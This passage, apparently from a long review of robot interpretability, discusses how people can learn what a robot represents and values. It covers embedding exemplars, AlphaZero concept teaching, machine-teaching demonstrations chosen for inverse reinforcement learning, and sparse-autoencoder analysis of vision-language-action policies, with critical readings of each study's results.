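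For the coffee table, a few extreme examples would probably be enough to introduce the value, and most of the others should show scenes where plausible rules give different answers. The laptop-and-phone scene is neither extreme nor typical, and an engineer would think of it only after asking what else the first labels could mean.

### Explaining a new signal by a familiar one

Examples can also explain without numbers attached. In explanation by example, a person who wants to know how a system treats something unfamiliar is shown the most similar known case, called an exemplar. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) tested whether a robot's embedding was suited to this. Its method, CLEA, learns an embedding from the choices people make while customising a robot.

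The researchers added a screen and a backpack to a Kuri, a small home robot, so that it could help people find objects in a room. Twenty-five people designed signals for four situations: the robot is ready for a command, is searching, has the item, or has found the item but needs help with it. Each signal combined a video on the screen, a sound and a head movement, chosen from a database of 5,192 videos, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements. Participants could browse up to a hundred options at a time and try the promising ones on the robot, and they tried 73 on average.

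CLEA treats each of these tries as a hint about what people find relevant. It uses the same error formula as SIRL to pull the options a person tried closer together, do the same for the options they ignored, and push the two groups apart. Unlike answering SIRL's similarity questions, this takes no extra work, since people were exploring the options anyway.

Another 42 people then ranked signals until each had a favourite. For each favourite, the researchers found the nearest signal from the first group's finished designs and measured the cosine similarity between the two embeddings:

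cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers compared CLEA with an untrained network, a large pretrained network and two networks that had learned to reconstruct the signals: an autoencoder and a variational autoencoder (VAE). They also combined CLEA with each of these two autoencoders.

| Type of signal | CLEA | CLEA + autoencoder | CLEA + VAE |
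|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.239 | 0.169 | 0.136 |
| Sound | 0.248 | 0.250 | 0.193 |
| Head movement | 0.203 | 0.198 | 0.307 |

An embedding trained with CLEA performed best for every type of signal, and its lead over the methods without CLEA was statistically significant. Dennler and colleagues conclude that CLEA makes embeddings more explainable, but they measured similarity to an exemplar, which is only a proxy for explainability. They did not give participants exemplars as explanations or test what anyone understood. A more direct test would show people some exemplars and ask them to predict which of two new signals the robot treats as more similar to a given signal.

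Even the highest proxy score, 0.307, corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees, so the nearest exemplars were not especially near. Cosine similarities from different embeddings are also hard to compare, because shifting every vector by the same amount can change the similarities without changing the distances. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding 10 to the first entry of both raises it to 0.995. An embedding that gave every signal nearly the same vector would get an excellent score even though its exemplars would explain nothing.

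The way the researchers chose signals for the ranking study further complicates the result. They started from the first group's designs and looked up the closest entries in the database, with each lookup using one of the embeddings being compared. Every favourite was therefore already close to some exemplar in at least one embedding.

Some individual examples are more suggestive. The researchers looked for the image most similar to one that a user had chosen for "searching". The reconstruction methods returned pictures with a similar square layout, while the CLEA embeddings returned other map-like images. For "has the item", the CLEA embeddings returned containers. A person could learn something from such examples, but the researchers selected these few cases as illustrations.

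Physical resemblance can be a bad guide to choosing exemplars. Dennler and colleagues note that head gestures of fear and excitement have very similar joint positions but very different meanings to people. If an embedding places them side by side, an excited gesture could serve as the exemplar for a frightened one. Showing people this near-identical pair, along with how far apart the robot places the two gestures, would be a good way to find out whether it represents meaning or only joint positions.

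### Teaching a concept the person does not have

Because f̂ translates into concepts the person already has, the labels leave out anything else the robot tracks. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could still use labelled situations to teach people something new. The closest experiment here involves the chess program AlphaZero rather than a robot.

Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network, which proposes moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal values, even though it had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*,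 Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Nobody can label positions with a concept that nobody has, so Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's own preferences instead of labels. They compared the line of play it preferred in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal space, with as little total weight as possible, such that

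vᵀz⁺ₜ ≥ vᵀz⁻ₜ

at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the internal values along the preferred and the rejected line. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. They took their positions from places where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move, which is another way of choosing examples by disagreement.

To find which of the resulting directions were useful for teaching, the researchers took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating each direction's concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped much less. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because these could be reconstructed about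 as well from grandmasters' games as from AlphaZero's, which suggested that they weren't new.

The remaining concepts had no names, and the researchers presented them only through examples, each a position with AlphaZero's preferred continuation. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, giving the move they thought best. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

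| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Their scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

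A puzzle for one of the concepts shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The resulting positions differ only in that pawn. In a critical continuation, White gives up the queen, which works only because the pawn on h6 has exposed Black's king. White is then better, but would be lost if the pawn had not moved. A near-identical pair like this would also help in the coffee table example. The player who studied this concept got none of the four puzzles right beforehand and two of four afterwards.

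*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a concept that the examples failed to teach, which involved playing for space and activity despite having less material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying the examples, but in a later puzzle considered its move and rejected it. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. However, someone can know what a system would do and disagree with it. People who live with a robot need to predict its actions, so it would be better to ask them "What will it do?" than "What is best?"

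It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues report a comparison with random positions for the weaker version of AlphaZero, but not for the grandmasters. The researchers acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, but consider this less likely with players this experienced. The new puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since the puzzles were randomly divided into earlier and later ones. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

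A kitchen is a less favourable setting than chess. A robot and its user perceive the same table differently, whereas the grandmasters and AlphaZero saw the same board. The grandmasters were also exceptionally good at finding patterns in the kind of example they received, and Schut and colleagues suggest that other learners may need different teaching. Above all, AlphaZero's strength was a good reason to think its unfamiliar ideas were worth learning. If a household robot tracks something its user has never thought of, that may be useful knowledge, or it may be a shortcut like the blue towel in Gerigk and colleagues' experiment. The user would want to know about such a shortcut to predict what the robot will do, and then have someone correct the robot.

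For future work, Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responds. In the coffee table example, the person could similarly move the phone and watch the label change. This would let them test the rule they have in mind, whereas an engineer who chooses the pictures in advance can only guess what that rule is.

### How labelled examples can mislead

A set of examples can leave a false impression even if every label is accurate. If the phone is always next to the laptop in the pictures, people can't tell which one the robot tracks. Examples chosen to expose problems can also mislead, because someone who sees ten failures in a row may conclude that the robot nearly always fails. It helps to tell people how the examples were found and how common such scenes are. Exemplars can also fit some users better than others. Dennler and colleagues recruited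 both of their groups from students at a university, with median ages of 25 and 24, so the students' designs might include nothing similar to an older user's favourite signal.

Any error in f̂ also carries over to the labels. In the earlier example with three scenes, a map that had fitted its data perfectly gave 20 centimetres for a laptop 50 centimetres away. A person who sees this label will naturally blame the robot, but the robot may represent the distance correctly in a form that the map can't decode. The person may then spend time teaching the robot something it has already learned.

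The opposite error is more dangerous because the person can't detect it from the labels. If f̂ is flexible enough to work out the distance by itself, every label would agree with what the person sees, and the person would trust the robot around the laptop for no good reason. More examples of the same kind would only increase that trust. The engineer therefore has to rule this error out with control tasks and interventions before showing anyone the labels.

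If f̂ is typically off by 8 centimetres on held-out scenes, labels of 20 and 25 centimetres are no evidence that the robot distinguishes the two. Showing the typical error next to each label would help, provided that the engineer measured it in scenes like the one on display, because the error on an empty table is a poor guide to the error on a cluttered one.

Finally, the person and the robot may see different things. Suppose a mug hides the phone from the robot's camera but not from the person. A robot that tracks the distance to the nearest device would then give the distance to the laptop, and the person would wrongly conclude that it ignores phones. Teaching the robot a new feature would not fix this, because the phone would still be hidden from the camera. Showing the robot's camera image next to the person's view would make such mismatches much easier to spot.

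A still image can also leave out the past. Bobu and colleagues define both representations over a history of observations, so a robot may still take account of a phone it saw two seconds ago, even if a newspaper now covers it. The label would look like a mistake in a photo, but a clip that starts before the phone was covered would explain it. Sensor noise can also make the labels for the same table vary slightly from one moment to the next. An engineer should record each scene in a near-identical pair several times, and check that the labels differ more between the scenes than within each one, before relying on the pair.

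## Choosing robot behaviour that reveals the learned reward

Labelled examples show a person the robot's value for "distance to the laptop", but not how heavily the robot weighs that value in its decisions. Watching the robot act can reveal the weights without any labels. If the arm takes a longer path to avoid the laptop, its reward function must penalise closeness to the laptop more than a few extra steps.

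Most robot behaviour reveals little about the learned reward. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* that a self-driving car on an empty motorway stays in its lane at the speed limit whether its reward function favours efficiency or distance from other cars. Merging next to another car reveals more, because an aggressive car speeds up and cuts in, while a defensive one brakes and merges behind. Huang and colleagues propose a training phase in which the robot shows people a few such situations, so that people don't have to wait for them to come up.

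Choosing the situations is a problem in machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows the answer looks for a small set of examples from which a particular learner will infer it. Here the teacher is a program that knows the robot's weights, and the learner is a person. The program needs a model of how the person learns. Researchers usually assume that people do something like inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a method robots use to learn from people. In IRL, the learner infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is the best available under that function.

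### What one trajectory rules out

Suppose a robot arm pays a cost a for every step and an extra cost b for every step near the laptop, and always takes the cheapest path. In one scene it can reach the cup in 5 steps, 2 of them near the laptop, or in 8 steps with none near it. It takes the longer path. That path costs 8a and the shorter one 5a + 2b, so

8a ≤ 5a + 2b, and therefore b/a ≥ 1.5.

In another scene the short path has 5 steps with only 1 near the laptop, and the long path again has 8 steps with none. This time the arm takes the short path, so

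5a + b ≤ 8a, and therefore b/a ≤ 3.

The extra penalty for being near the laptop for one step is therefore between 1.5 and 3 times the penalty for the step itself. The size of each penalty remains unknown, because doubling both a and b would not change any of the robot's choices.

Someone who has worked this out can predict what the robot will do in some new scenes, but not in all of them:

| Paths available in a new scene | The robot takes the detour if | Prediction |
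|---|---|---|
| 5 steps with 3 near the laptop, or 9 with none | b/a is above 1.33 | Detour |
| 5 steps with 1 near the laptop, or 9 with none | b/a is above 4 | Short path |
| 5 steps with 1 near the laptop, or 7 with none | b/a is above 2 | Unclear |

The unclear scene would make a good third demonstration by the robot, because either choice would narrow the range.

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "behaviour equivalence class" for the set of weights under which a trajectory is still optimal. The class of the detour in the first scene is every combination with b/a ≥ 1.5. In general, each alternative path gives one inequality:

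wᵀ(μ_robot − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights, and μ is the list of feature totals along a path. In the first scene, the totals for steps and for steps near the laptop are (8, 0) on the chosen path and (5, 2) on the other. With w = (−a, −b), the inequality becomes −3a + 2b ≥ 0, as before.

Lee and colleagues compare demonstrations by measuring how many possible weights each one leaves. Since only the ratios between weights matter, they fix the length of w at 1, which places the possible weights on the surface of a sphere, or on a circle with only two features. A person who knows only that steps lower the reward starts with half the circle, or 180 degrees. The detour reduces this to 34 degrees, and the short path in the second scene then reduces it to 15. Starting with the short path would have left 162 degrees, because a robot that ignores laptops, or even favours them, would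 have taken it too.

This works only if the person realises that the robot could have taken the other path. If the short path looks blocked from where they sit, they learn nothing about the laptop from the detour.

### Watchers who reason approximately

A perfect IRL learner discards any weights under which another path would have been slightly better. If a is 1 and b is 1.4, the detour in the first scene has a penalty of 8 and the short path 7.8, so the learner rules out b = 1.4 as firmly as b = 0.5. Huang and colleagues doubt that people can do this, because people don't have the robot's exact trajectory as data and can't necessarily tell the best path from one that is almost as good.

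The researchers therefore tried several models of an approximate learner. In some, the learner keeps a candidate set of weights if it would produce a path close enough to the robot's. In others, the learner keeps every candidate but multiplies its probability by exp(−λd), where d is the distance between the two paths and λ sets how strict the learner is. With λ at 1 and distance measured as the difference in cost, the candidate 1.4 is multiplied by 0.82 and the candidate 0.5 by only 0.14. Distance can also mean the physical gap between the paths. In the coarsest version, the learner notices only the general strategy, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it.

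In a user study about driving, examples chosen using one of the approximate models helped people predict the car's behaviour in new situations significantly better than examples chosen for a perfect learner. Examples chosen using the other approximate models worked about as well as those for a perfect learner. Participants also predicted better when the examples covered every strategy the car might adopt. For an aggressive car, for instance, the examples had to include a case in which braking and merging behind was its best option. Combining an approximate model with a requirement to cover all strategies gave the best results. A perfect learner wouldn't need that coverage once the weights were clear, so people may be learning partly by remembering the kinds of behaviour they have seen. Huang and colleagues call for better models of how people extrapolate from examples.

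The robots in these studies always behave optimally, and the program only chooses the scenes. People who teach by demonstration also change what they do. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues had 59 people move through a small grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others earned one if a partner who watched them could find that goal. For two of the goals, those who were showing chose a route that made the goal easier to identify in 1.82 of three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were simply doing the task. In a second experiment, participants lost points for stepping on some tile colours, while others were safe. People who were showing the task walked across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them, which a person simply heading for the goal had no reason to do. A standard IRL algorithm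 learned more from these trajectories than from efficient ones.

A robot could exaggerate in the same way, for example by circling a mug to show that mugs don't matter. But a watcher who took this for ordinary behaviour might conclude that the robot's reward function favours being near mugs. Choosing revealing scenes avoids this problem, because the watcher sees only what the robot would do anyway.

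### Choosing demonstrations by what the person expects

A demonstration is most useful when it differs from what the person would have predicted. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery robot whose reward function penalises driving through mud as much as taking three steps. The robot first takes two extra steps to go around some mud, so a person can infer that the mud penalty is equal to at least two steps. They might now expect the robot to take almost any detour to avoid mud, including one of four extra steps. When it drives through the mud instead, they learn that the penalty is equal to at most four steps.

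Standard IRL can miss the value of the second demonstration because it uses different alternatives. Each alternative changes a single action on the robot's path, and the robot then behaves optimally. One such path avoids the mud at first and goes through it later. No reward function in this setting would produce that path, and a person is unlikely to think of it.

Lee and colleagues' program looks for alternatives that the person might really expect:

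1. Start with a set of weights that the person might currently believe in, such as all weights that make steps costly.
2. Draw a sample of weights from this set.
3. For every available scene, plan the path that a robot with each of the sampled weights would take. These paths are the counterfactuals.
4. Compare each counterfactual with the real robot's path in the same scene, and write down the resulting inequality.
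5. Show the person the scene whose inequalities shrink the set by the largest factor. Remove the weights it rules out, then return to step 2. Stop when no scene would shrink the set any further.

At the coffee table, the detour shrinks the set by a factor of 5.3 and the short path by a factor of only 1.1, so the program would show the detour first. Drawing a new sample after each demonstration makes the counterfactuals match what the person should believe at that point. Huang and colleagues' method keeps its original sample, and Lee and colleagues argue that this makes the result depend on which weights that sample happened to contain.

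The program can also introduce the features gradually. It first leaves out every demonstration that conveys anything about a chosen feature and teaches what it can about the others. It then repeats this with a different feature left out, and uses all demonstrations only at the end. The first feature it leaves out is the one that appears in the fewest inequalities, because a feature that appears in many, such as the penalty for a step, is useful for comparison early on. The program can't teach a single feature in isolation, because demonstrations only reveal ratios. For the delivery robot, it could teach the penalty for mud relative to steps, then the value of a recharging station relative to steps, and finally all three together.

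### What people learned from the demonstrations

Lee and colleagues tested the method online with 216 people, but excluded four of them for unusually low scores. Participants learned about three simulated robots: the delivery robot, one that crossed two kinds of costly tile, and one that could save effort by riding a skateboard or using a path. The researchers told participants which features mattered but displayed the objects as abstract shapes, so that nobody could guess that mud is bad. After five or seven demonstrations, participants drew the route they expected the robot to take in each of six new scenes.

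The researchers compared four ways of choosing the demonstrations. Two used the program's counterfactuals, and two used the single-action changes of standard IRL. Within each pair, one introduced the features gradually. The percentages are correct predictions:

| Alternatives considered | Features introduced gradually | Easy scenes | Hard scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-action changes | No | 91% | 39% | 67% |
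| Single-action changes | Yes | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Counterfactuals | No | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Counterfactuals | Yes | 91% | 45% | 68% |

Counterfactuals made no significant difference overall. They raised the average on hard scenes from 37% to 44% and lowered it on easy scenes from 90% to 83%. The improvement on hard scenes was barely significant (p = 0.048), and participants taught with counterfactuals reported more mental effort. The loss on easy scenes came from the group that met all the features at once. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected. Introducing the features gradually seems to have prevented the loss, although it had no significant effect on its own.

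All four sets of demonstrations left the same amount of uncertainty about the weights, so a perfect IRL learner should have done about equally well with any of them. People did better with some sets than with others, and even the best group got more than half of the hard scenes wrong.

The model of the watcher was better at predicting where people would fail. Lee and colleagues rated a scene as hard if few of the weights a person might believe would lead them to the correct path. Suppose the person knows that b/a is between 1.5 and 3, and the true value is 2.8. The robot can take 5 steps, 3 of them near the laptop, or 13 steps with none near it. The detour is better if b/a is above about 2.7, so the robot takes it, but most of the values the person still considers possible would lead them to expect the short path. Participants predicted 86% of the easy scenes correctly, 71% of the medium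 ones and 40% of the hard ones, and they tended to be less confident about the harder ones. An engineer could use this measure to choose which scenes to test people on before they work with the robot.

### Showing people a path the robot would not take

Someone watching the robot needs to think of the right alternative, but a teacher can simply show it. Mathematics teachers do something similar with erroneous examples, in which pupils explain and correct a wrong solution. Narayan (2025) tried this with robots in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a thesis completed in May 2025 and posted in August 2026.

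Participants learned about two of the simulated robots from Lee and colleagues' work, the delivery robot (now a taxi carrying a package) and the skateboard robot. They watched demonstrations by each robot, took short tests along the way, and saw the correct path next to their own whenever they made a mistake. Everyone received the same demonstrations and test scenes, but the tests differed between three groups. The control group drew the path they expected. The self-explanation group also gave their reasons. The erroneous-example group saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, drew the correct one and explained that too. Narayan took the wrong paths from common mistakes in an earlier study by Lee and colleagues. For example, many people had sent the taxi through mud because they believed the penalty for mud was smaller than the penalty for two steps.

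Thirty-nine people took the first final test, and thirty of them took a second 24 to 36 hours later. The type of training made no significant difference to the number of correct paths on either test (p = 0.53 and p = 0.87). It also made no significant difference to how serious people's mistakes were, how much they felt they had learned, or how demanding they found the task. The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses.

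The thesis nevertheless suggests that erroneous examples and self-explanation improve retention, because both groups gave more correct answers on the second test than on the first, while the control group gave fewer. This difference was not significant either (p = 0.59), and dropouts may have influenced it, since five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group dropped out, compared with two in each of the other groups. Narayan estimates that a convincing test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40, so the study can't rule out a benefit, though there is currently no good reason to expect one.

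The written explanations are rare evidence of how people reason about a robot's behaviour. Two coders sorted 363 of them into categories and agreed on 78% of those that both read. Of the 25 people who gave explanations, 15 mostly wrote about costs and trade-offs, as the IRL model assumes. The others mostly restated the task, said how confident or confused they were, referred back to earlier demonstrations, or wrote something else. One participant reported having "simply followed the demonstration". Those who wrote about trade-offs generally predicted the robot's paths better, but the other groups had only one to four members each. It is also unclear whether this reasoning helped them or whether people who are good at such puzzles tend to explain themselves this way.

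### Using more than one environment

Even a perfect learner may need to see the robot in several environments. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. For instance, if there is never a phone on the table, changing the weight on phones wouldn't change what the robot does there. They study people teaching robots, and their learners are algorithms, but some of their results also apply to a person learning from a robot.

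The weights can remain ambiguous even if every feature is present. Larian and colleagues describe two small grids with the same two kinds of cell in different arrangements. One grid lets a learner narrow down the weights further than the other. At the coffee table, the furniture might allow only one detour, which adds three steps and avoids two steps near the laptop. The robot would take this detour every time, and seeing it a hundred times would still show only that b/a is at least 1.5.

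Larian and colleagues also compare kinds of feedback. When a teacher can give only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrow the weights down most, because a demonstrated path must be at least as good as every alternative from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between two paths narrow the weights down more than demonstrations do, since they can also rank two bad paths. A robot could offer comparisons too, by showing a person two paths and indicating which one has the higher reward, so that the person doesn't have to think of the alternative. The advantage of a single demonstration may be smaller for people than for an algorithm, because a person watching a detour will probably consider one or two alternatives rather than all of them.

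Their teaching program first selects environments that reveal different things about the weights, then selects feedback within them. The simulations used 50 environments in each of two grid-based tasks, with ten held back for testing. When the program taught with demonstrations, it needed an average of 4.3 environments in one task and 5.5 in the other, and the learner then made almost no serious mistakes in the test environments. This suggests that a few well-chosen environments may contain most of what there is to learn about a robot with a simple reward function. However, the simulated learner never overlooked an alternative or forgot a demonstration, as a person might.

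### When the watcher does not know the features

The methods for teaching people assume that the person watching already knows which features matter. Huang and colleagues state this assumption, and Lee and colleagues told their participants the features in advance, so participants only had to learn the weights from the demonstrations.

Someone who doesn't know about a feature in the robot's reward can draw the wrong conclusion from good demonstrations. Suppose the robot gets a penalty of 1 for every step, plus 0.5 for a step near the laptop and 2 for a step near a phone. A phone lies beside the laptop, and the short path has 5 steps, 2 of them near both devices. Its total penalty is 5 + 1 + 4 = 10, so the robot takes an 8-step detour around them. A person who thinks only of the laptop concludes that the laptop penalty is at least 1.5 times the step penalty (b/a ≥ 1.5), although it is really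 0.5 times. They will expect the robot to keep well away from laptops, and they may leave their own laptop in its path.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a missing feature can matter. They represent what the learner perceives as a matrix A that is applied to the true features. Any change v in the features with Av = 0 is invisible to the learner. The teaching risk is

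ρ = max wᵀv, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

where w has length 1. It measures how much reward can depend on something the learner can't perceive. If the learner's behaviour matches the teacher's in every respect that the learner perceives, the difference in true reward is at most ρ times the distance between their feature totals. In the example with the phone, the risk is 0.87 for someone who knows about steps and laptops but not phones. For someone who knows about steps and phones but not laptops, it is only 0.22, because the robot's weight on laptops is small.

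When the learner is missing a feature, the robot's best behaviour may not be the best demonstration. Haug and colleagues describe a row of five cells in which the reward rises from left to right, and a learner who can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal behaviour is to go to the right-hand end and stay near it. This learner can't distinguish that from doing the same at the left-hand end, so it may go left and end up with the lowest rewards. A teacher who moves back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right earns less, but the learner loses less if it copies this on the wrong side.

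Haug and colleagues' solution is to teach features as well as give demonstrations, starting with the feature that reduces the risk most. In simulations, this worked consistently better than teaching features in a random order. They did not test it with people, but they suggest that teaching a person a feature could mean pointing out a quantity that person had overlooked.

Demonstrations can at least alert a person that something is missing. If somebody removes the phone and nothing else, the cost of the short path drops to 6 and the robot takes it. A person who considers only steps and the laptop sees two identical scenes in which the robot chose differently. They might look for another difference and notice the phone. They might also decide that the two paths are about equally good for the robot, or that the robot is unreliable. An approximate learner is especially likely to accept one of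 these last two explanations, because it tolerates demonstrations that don't quite fit.

These methods also need a robot whose reward function is a weighted sum of features that someone can list. A VLA trained to copy people's demonstrations has no such weights. An engineer could fit a reward function to its behaviour and choose demonstrations that teach that function, but the person would also learn any mistakes in the fit. Haug and colleagues' solution also starts from a fixed list of features that the teacher can explain. Engineers have to find such features in a VLA's embeddings before they can teach them.

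## Finding nameable features inside large robot policies

A linear probe can only test for a concept that somebody labelled in advance. This is a serious limitation with a VLA, because nobody has a list of its features. An engineer at the coffee table might probe for the laptop, the phone and the angle of the cup, but not think to check for a towel in the background that determines where the arm goes.

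The engineer could instead pick one entry of an embedding and look at the scenes where it is highest. This often gives no clear answer, because an embedding can hold more features than it has entries. Each feature then has its own direction in the internal space, and the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Suppose an embedding has two entries but represents three features. "Laptop close" adds only to the first entry, and "gripper closing" adds only to the second. "Hand above the mug" adds 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second per unit of strength. A high first entry could therefore mean that the laptop is close or that the hand is above the mug.

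### How a sparse autoencoder works

Engineers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network, to undo this mixing without labels. The method assumes that only a few features are active at any moment.

1. The engineer runs the robot and records the vector h of internal values at one layer, many thousands of times.
2. An encoder computes W_enc h + b_enc, which gives one number for each entry in a dictionary of candidate features.
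3. A sparsity rule keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, lists the active features and their strengths.
4. A decoder rebuilds the original vector as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature.
5. Training adjusts both matrices and the constants to make the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible on average.

Instead of the third step, older SAEs used a penalty on the total strength of the active features, as *Llama Scope* (2024) describes for a language model. Many versions also add a loss term to revive "dead" features, dictionary entries that have stopped being active.

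In the two-entry example, suppose the SAE has learned the three correct directions, keeps only the largest feature and has no constants. If the hand is above the mug with strength 2, the embedding is (1.2, 1.6). The encoder gives 1.2 for the laptop, 1.6 for the gripper and 2.0 for the mug, so the SAE keeps the mug feature and the decoder returns exactly (1.2, 1.6).

Suppose the laptop is close and the gripper is closing, each with strength 1, so that the embedding is (1, 1). The encoder gives 1, 1 and 1.4. The mug feature is again the one kept, although the hand is far from the mug, and the decoder returns (0.84, 1.12). The squared error is only 2% of the squared length of the original vector. Allowing more active features makes such mistakes less likely, but the loss never directly penalises a wrong feature, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are right.

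### Running the robot on the reconstruction

A stricter test is to replace the robot's internal values with the SAE's reconstruction during a task and count how often the robot still completes it. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenVLA and π0.5 in LIBERO. Their SAEs kept about 64 features active at a time. In π0.5, they tested both the vision-language backbone and the separate action expert.

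| Part of the network | Layer | Variance explained | Normal success | Success with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA | 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA | 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone | 0, 5, 11, 16 | 96.3–99.6% | 96.8% | 95.8–97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert | 0, 5, 11, 17 | 95.9–99.7% | 96.4% | 95.8–97.2% |

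OpenVLA failed completely at a layer where the SAE explained 99.9% of the variance. Jin and colleagues trace this to the way OpenVLA outputs movements. It encodes each action as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 steps on a scale, so a small error can shift a token to the next step. The arm typically slowed almost to a stop and stayed there because the camera image no longer changed. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better. The failure may therefore be due more to OpenVLA's sensitivity to small errors than to bad features, but engineers still have little assurance that those features capture what the robot needs.

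In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found the same problem in OpenVLA, where success fell to zero at every layer but the last. OpenVLA-OFT, the version that outputs continuous movements, still averaged 80% success across its layers, compared with 95% normally.

The reconstruction score can be misleading even when a policy outputs continuous movements. π0.5 plans 50 movements at once and represents each with a separate vector. When Grant and colleagues averaged these vectors before applying the SAE, the SAE still explained more than 95% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 90% to 3%. An SAE applied to each vector separately kept success at 81%. They think averaging erased the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Averaging did little harm to three other VLAs, or even improved their performance, so engineers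 have to repeat this test for every new robot.

### Linking features to events

A trained SAE produces features that are numbered but not named. Researchers who study language models can name a feature from the text that activates it or the words it makes more likely. A robot's output is movement, so Jin and colleagues look for features whose activity changes at recognisable moments in a task.

They first find these moments using only the path of the robot's hand. An algorithm picks the fewest points such that straight lines between them stay close to the whole path. The points tend to fall where the hand changes direction, for example when it reaches an object or starts to lift it. The researchers call these points keyframes and found about four to seven in each run.

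Next they group similar keyframes from different runs of a task into events. Two keyframes count as similar if the images around them look alike, the hand and gripper are in similar states, and they occur at similar stages of their runs. Position alone would not distinguish picking something up from putting something else down at almost the same spot. They discard any event that occurs in fewer than half of the task's runs.

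They then score every feature by how closely its activity around each keyframe matches one of three shapes: a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. If z is the feature's activation and t the time of the keyframe, the score is

max(0, Σ q(δ) · z(t + δ)), summed over δ from −5 to 5

where q is the shape, shifted so that its values add up to zero and scaled to length 1. A feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at the keyframe scores 1.65 on the step up. A feature that stays at 5 throughout scores zero, although its average activation is about nine times as high. The score is thus meant to separate features that respond to an event from those that are always busy.

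As an optional last step, a vision-language model takes several clips of the same event and returns a short phrase and one of six phases, such as "contact". These descriptions make the results easier to browse but don't affect the scores. They also describe events, whereas a person wants to know what a feature means. If a feature is active whenever the robot releases a cup, it may represent the release, the open gripper, or the sight of a cup standing on its own. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

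Keyframes also require the arm to do something noticeable. The researchers point out that an object slipping while the hand's path stays the same produces no keyframe. At the coffee table, a robot that ignores the laptop would also produce none, even though this is the mistake a person would want to find.

### Changing a feature while the robot works

To see whether the high-scoring features matter, Jin and colleagues change one feature at a time. They multiply its strength by a factor α and add only the resulting difference to the robot's internal values:

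h′ = h + (α − 1) · z_i · d_i

Here z_i is the feature's current strength and d_i is its direction. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 1.5 strengthens it by 50%. The edit preserves whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the experiment is possible even in OpenVLA.

The table gives the success rate after removing a single feature, averaged over the top few features of each kind. Ranges cover the four layers tested.

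| Part of the network | Normal | Features matched to events | Most active features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone | 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
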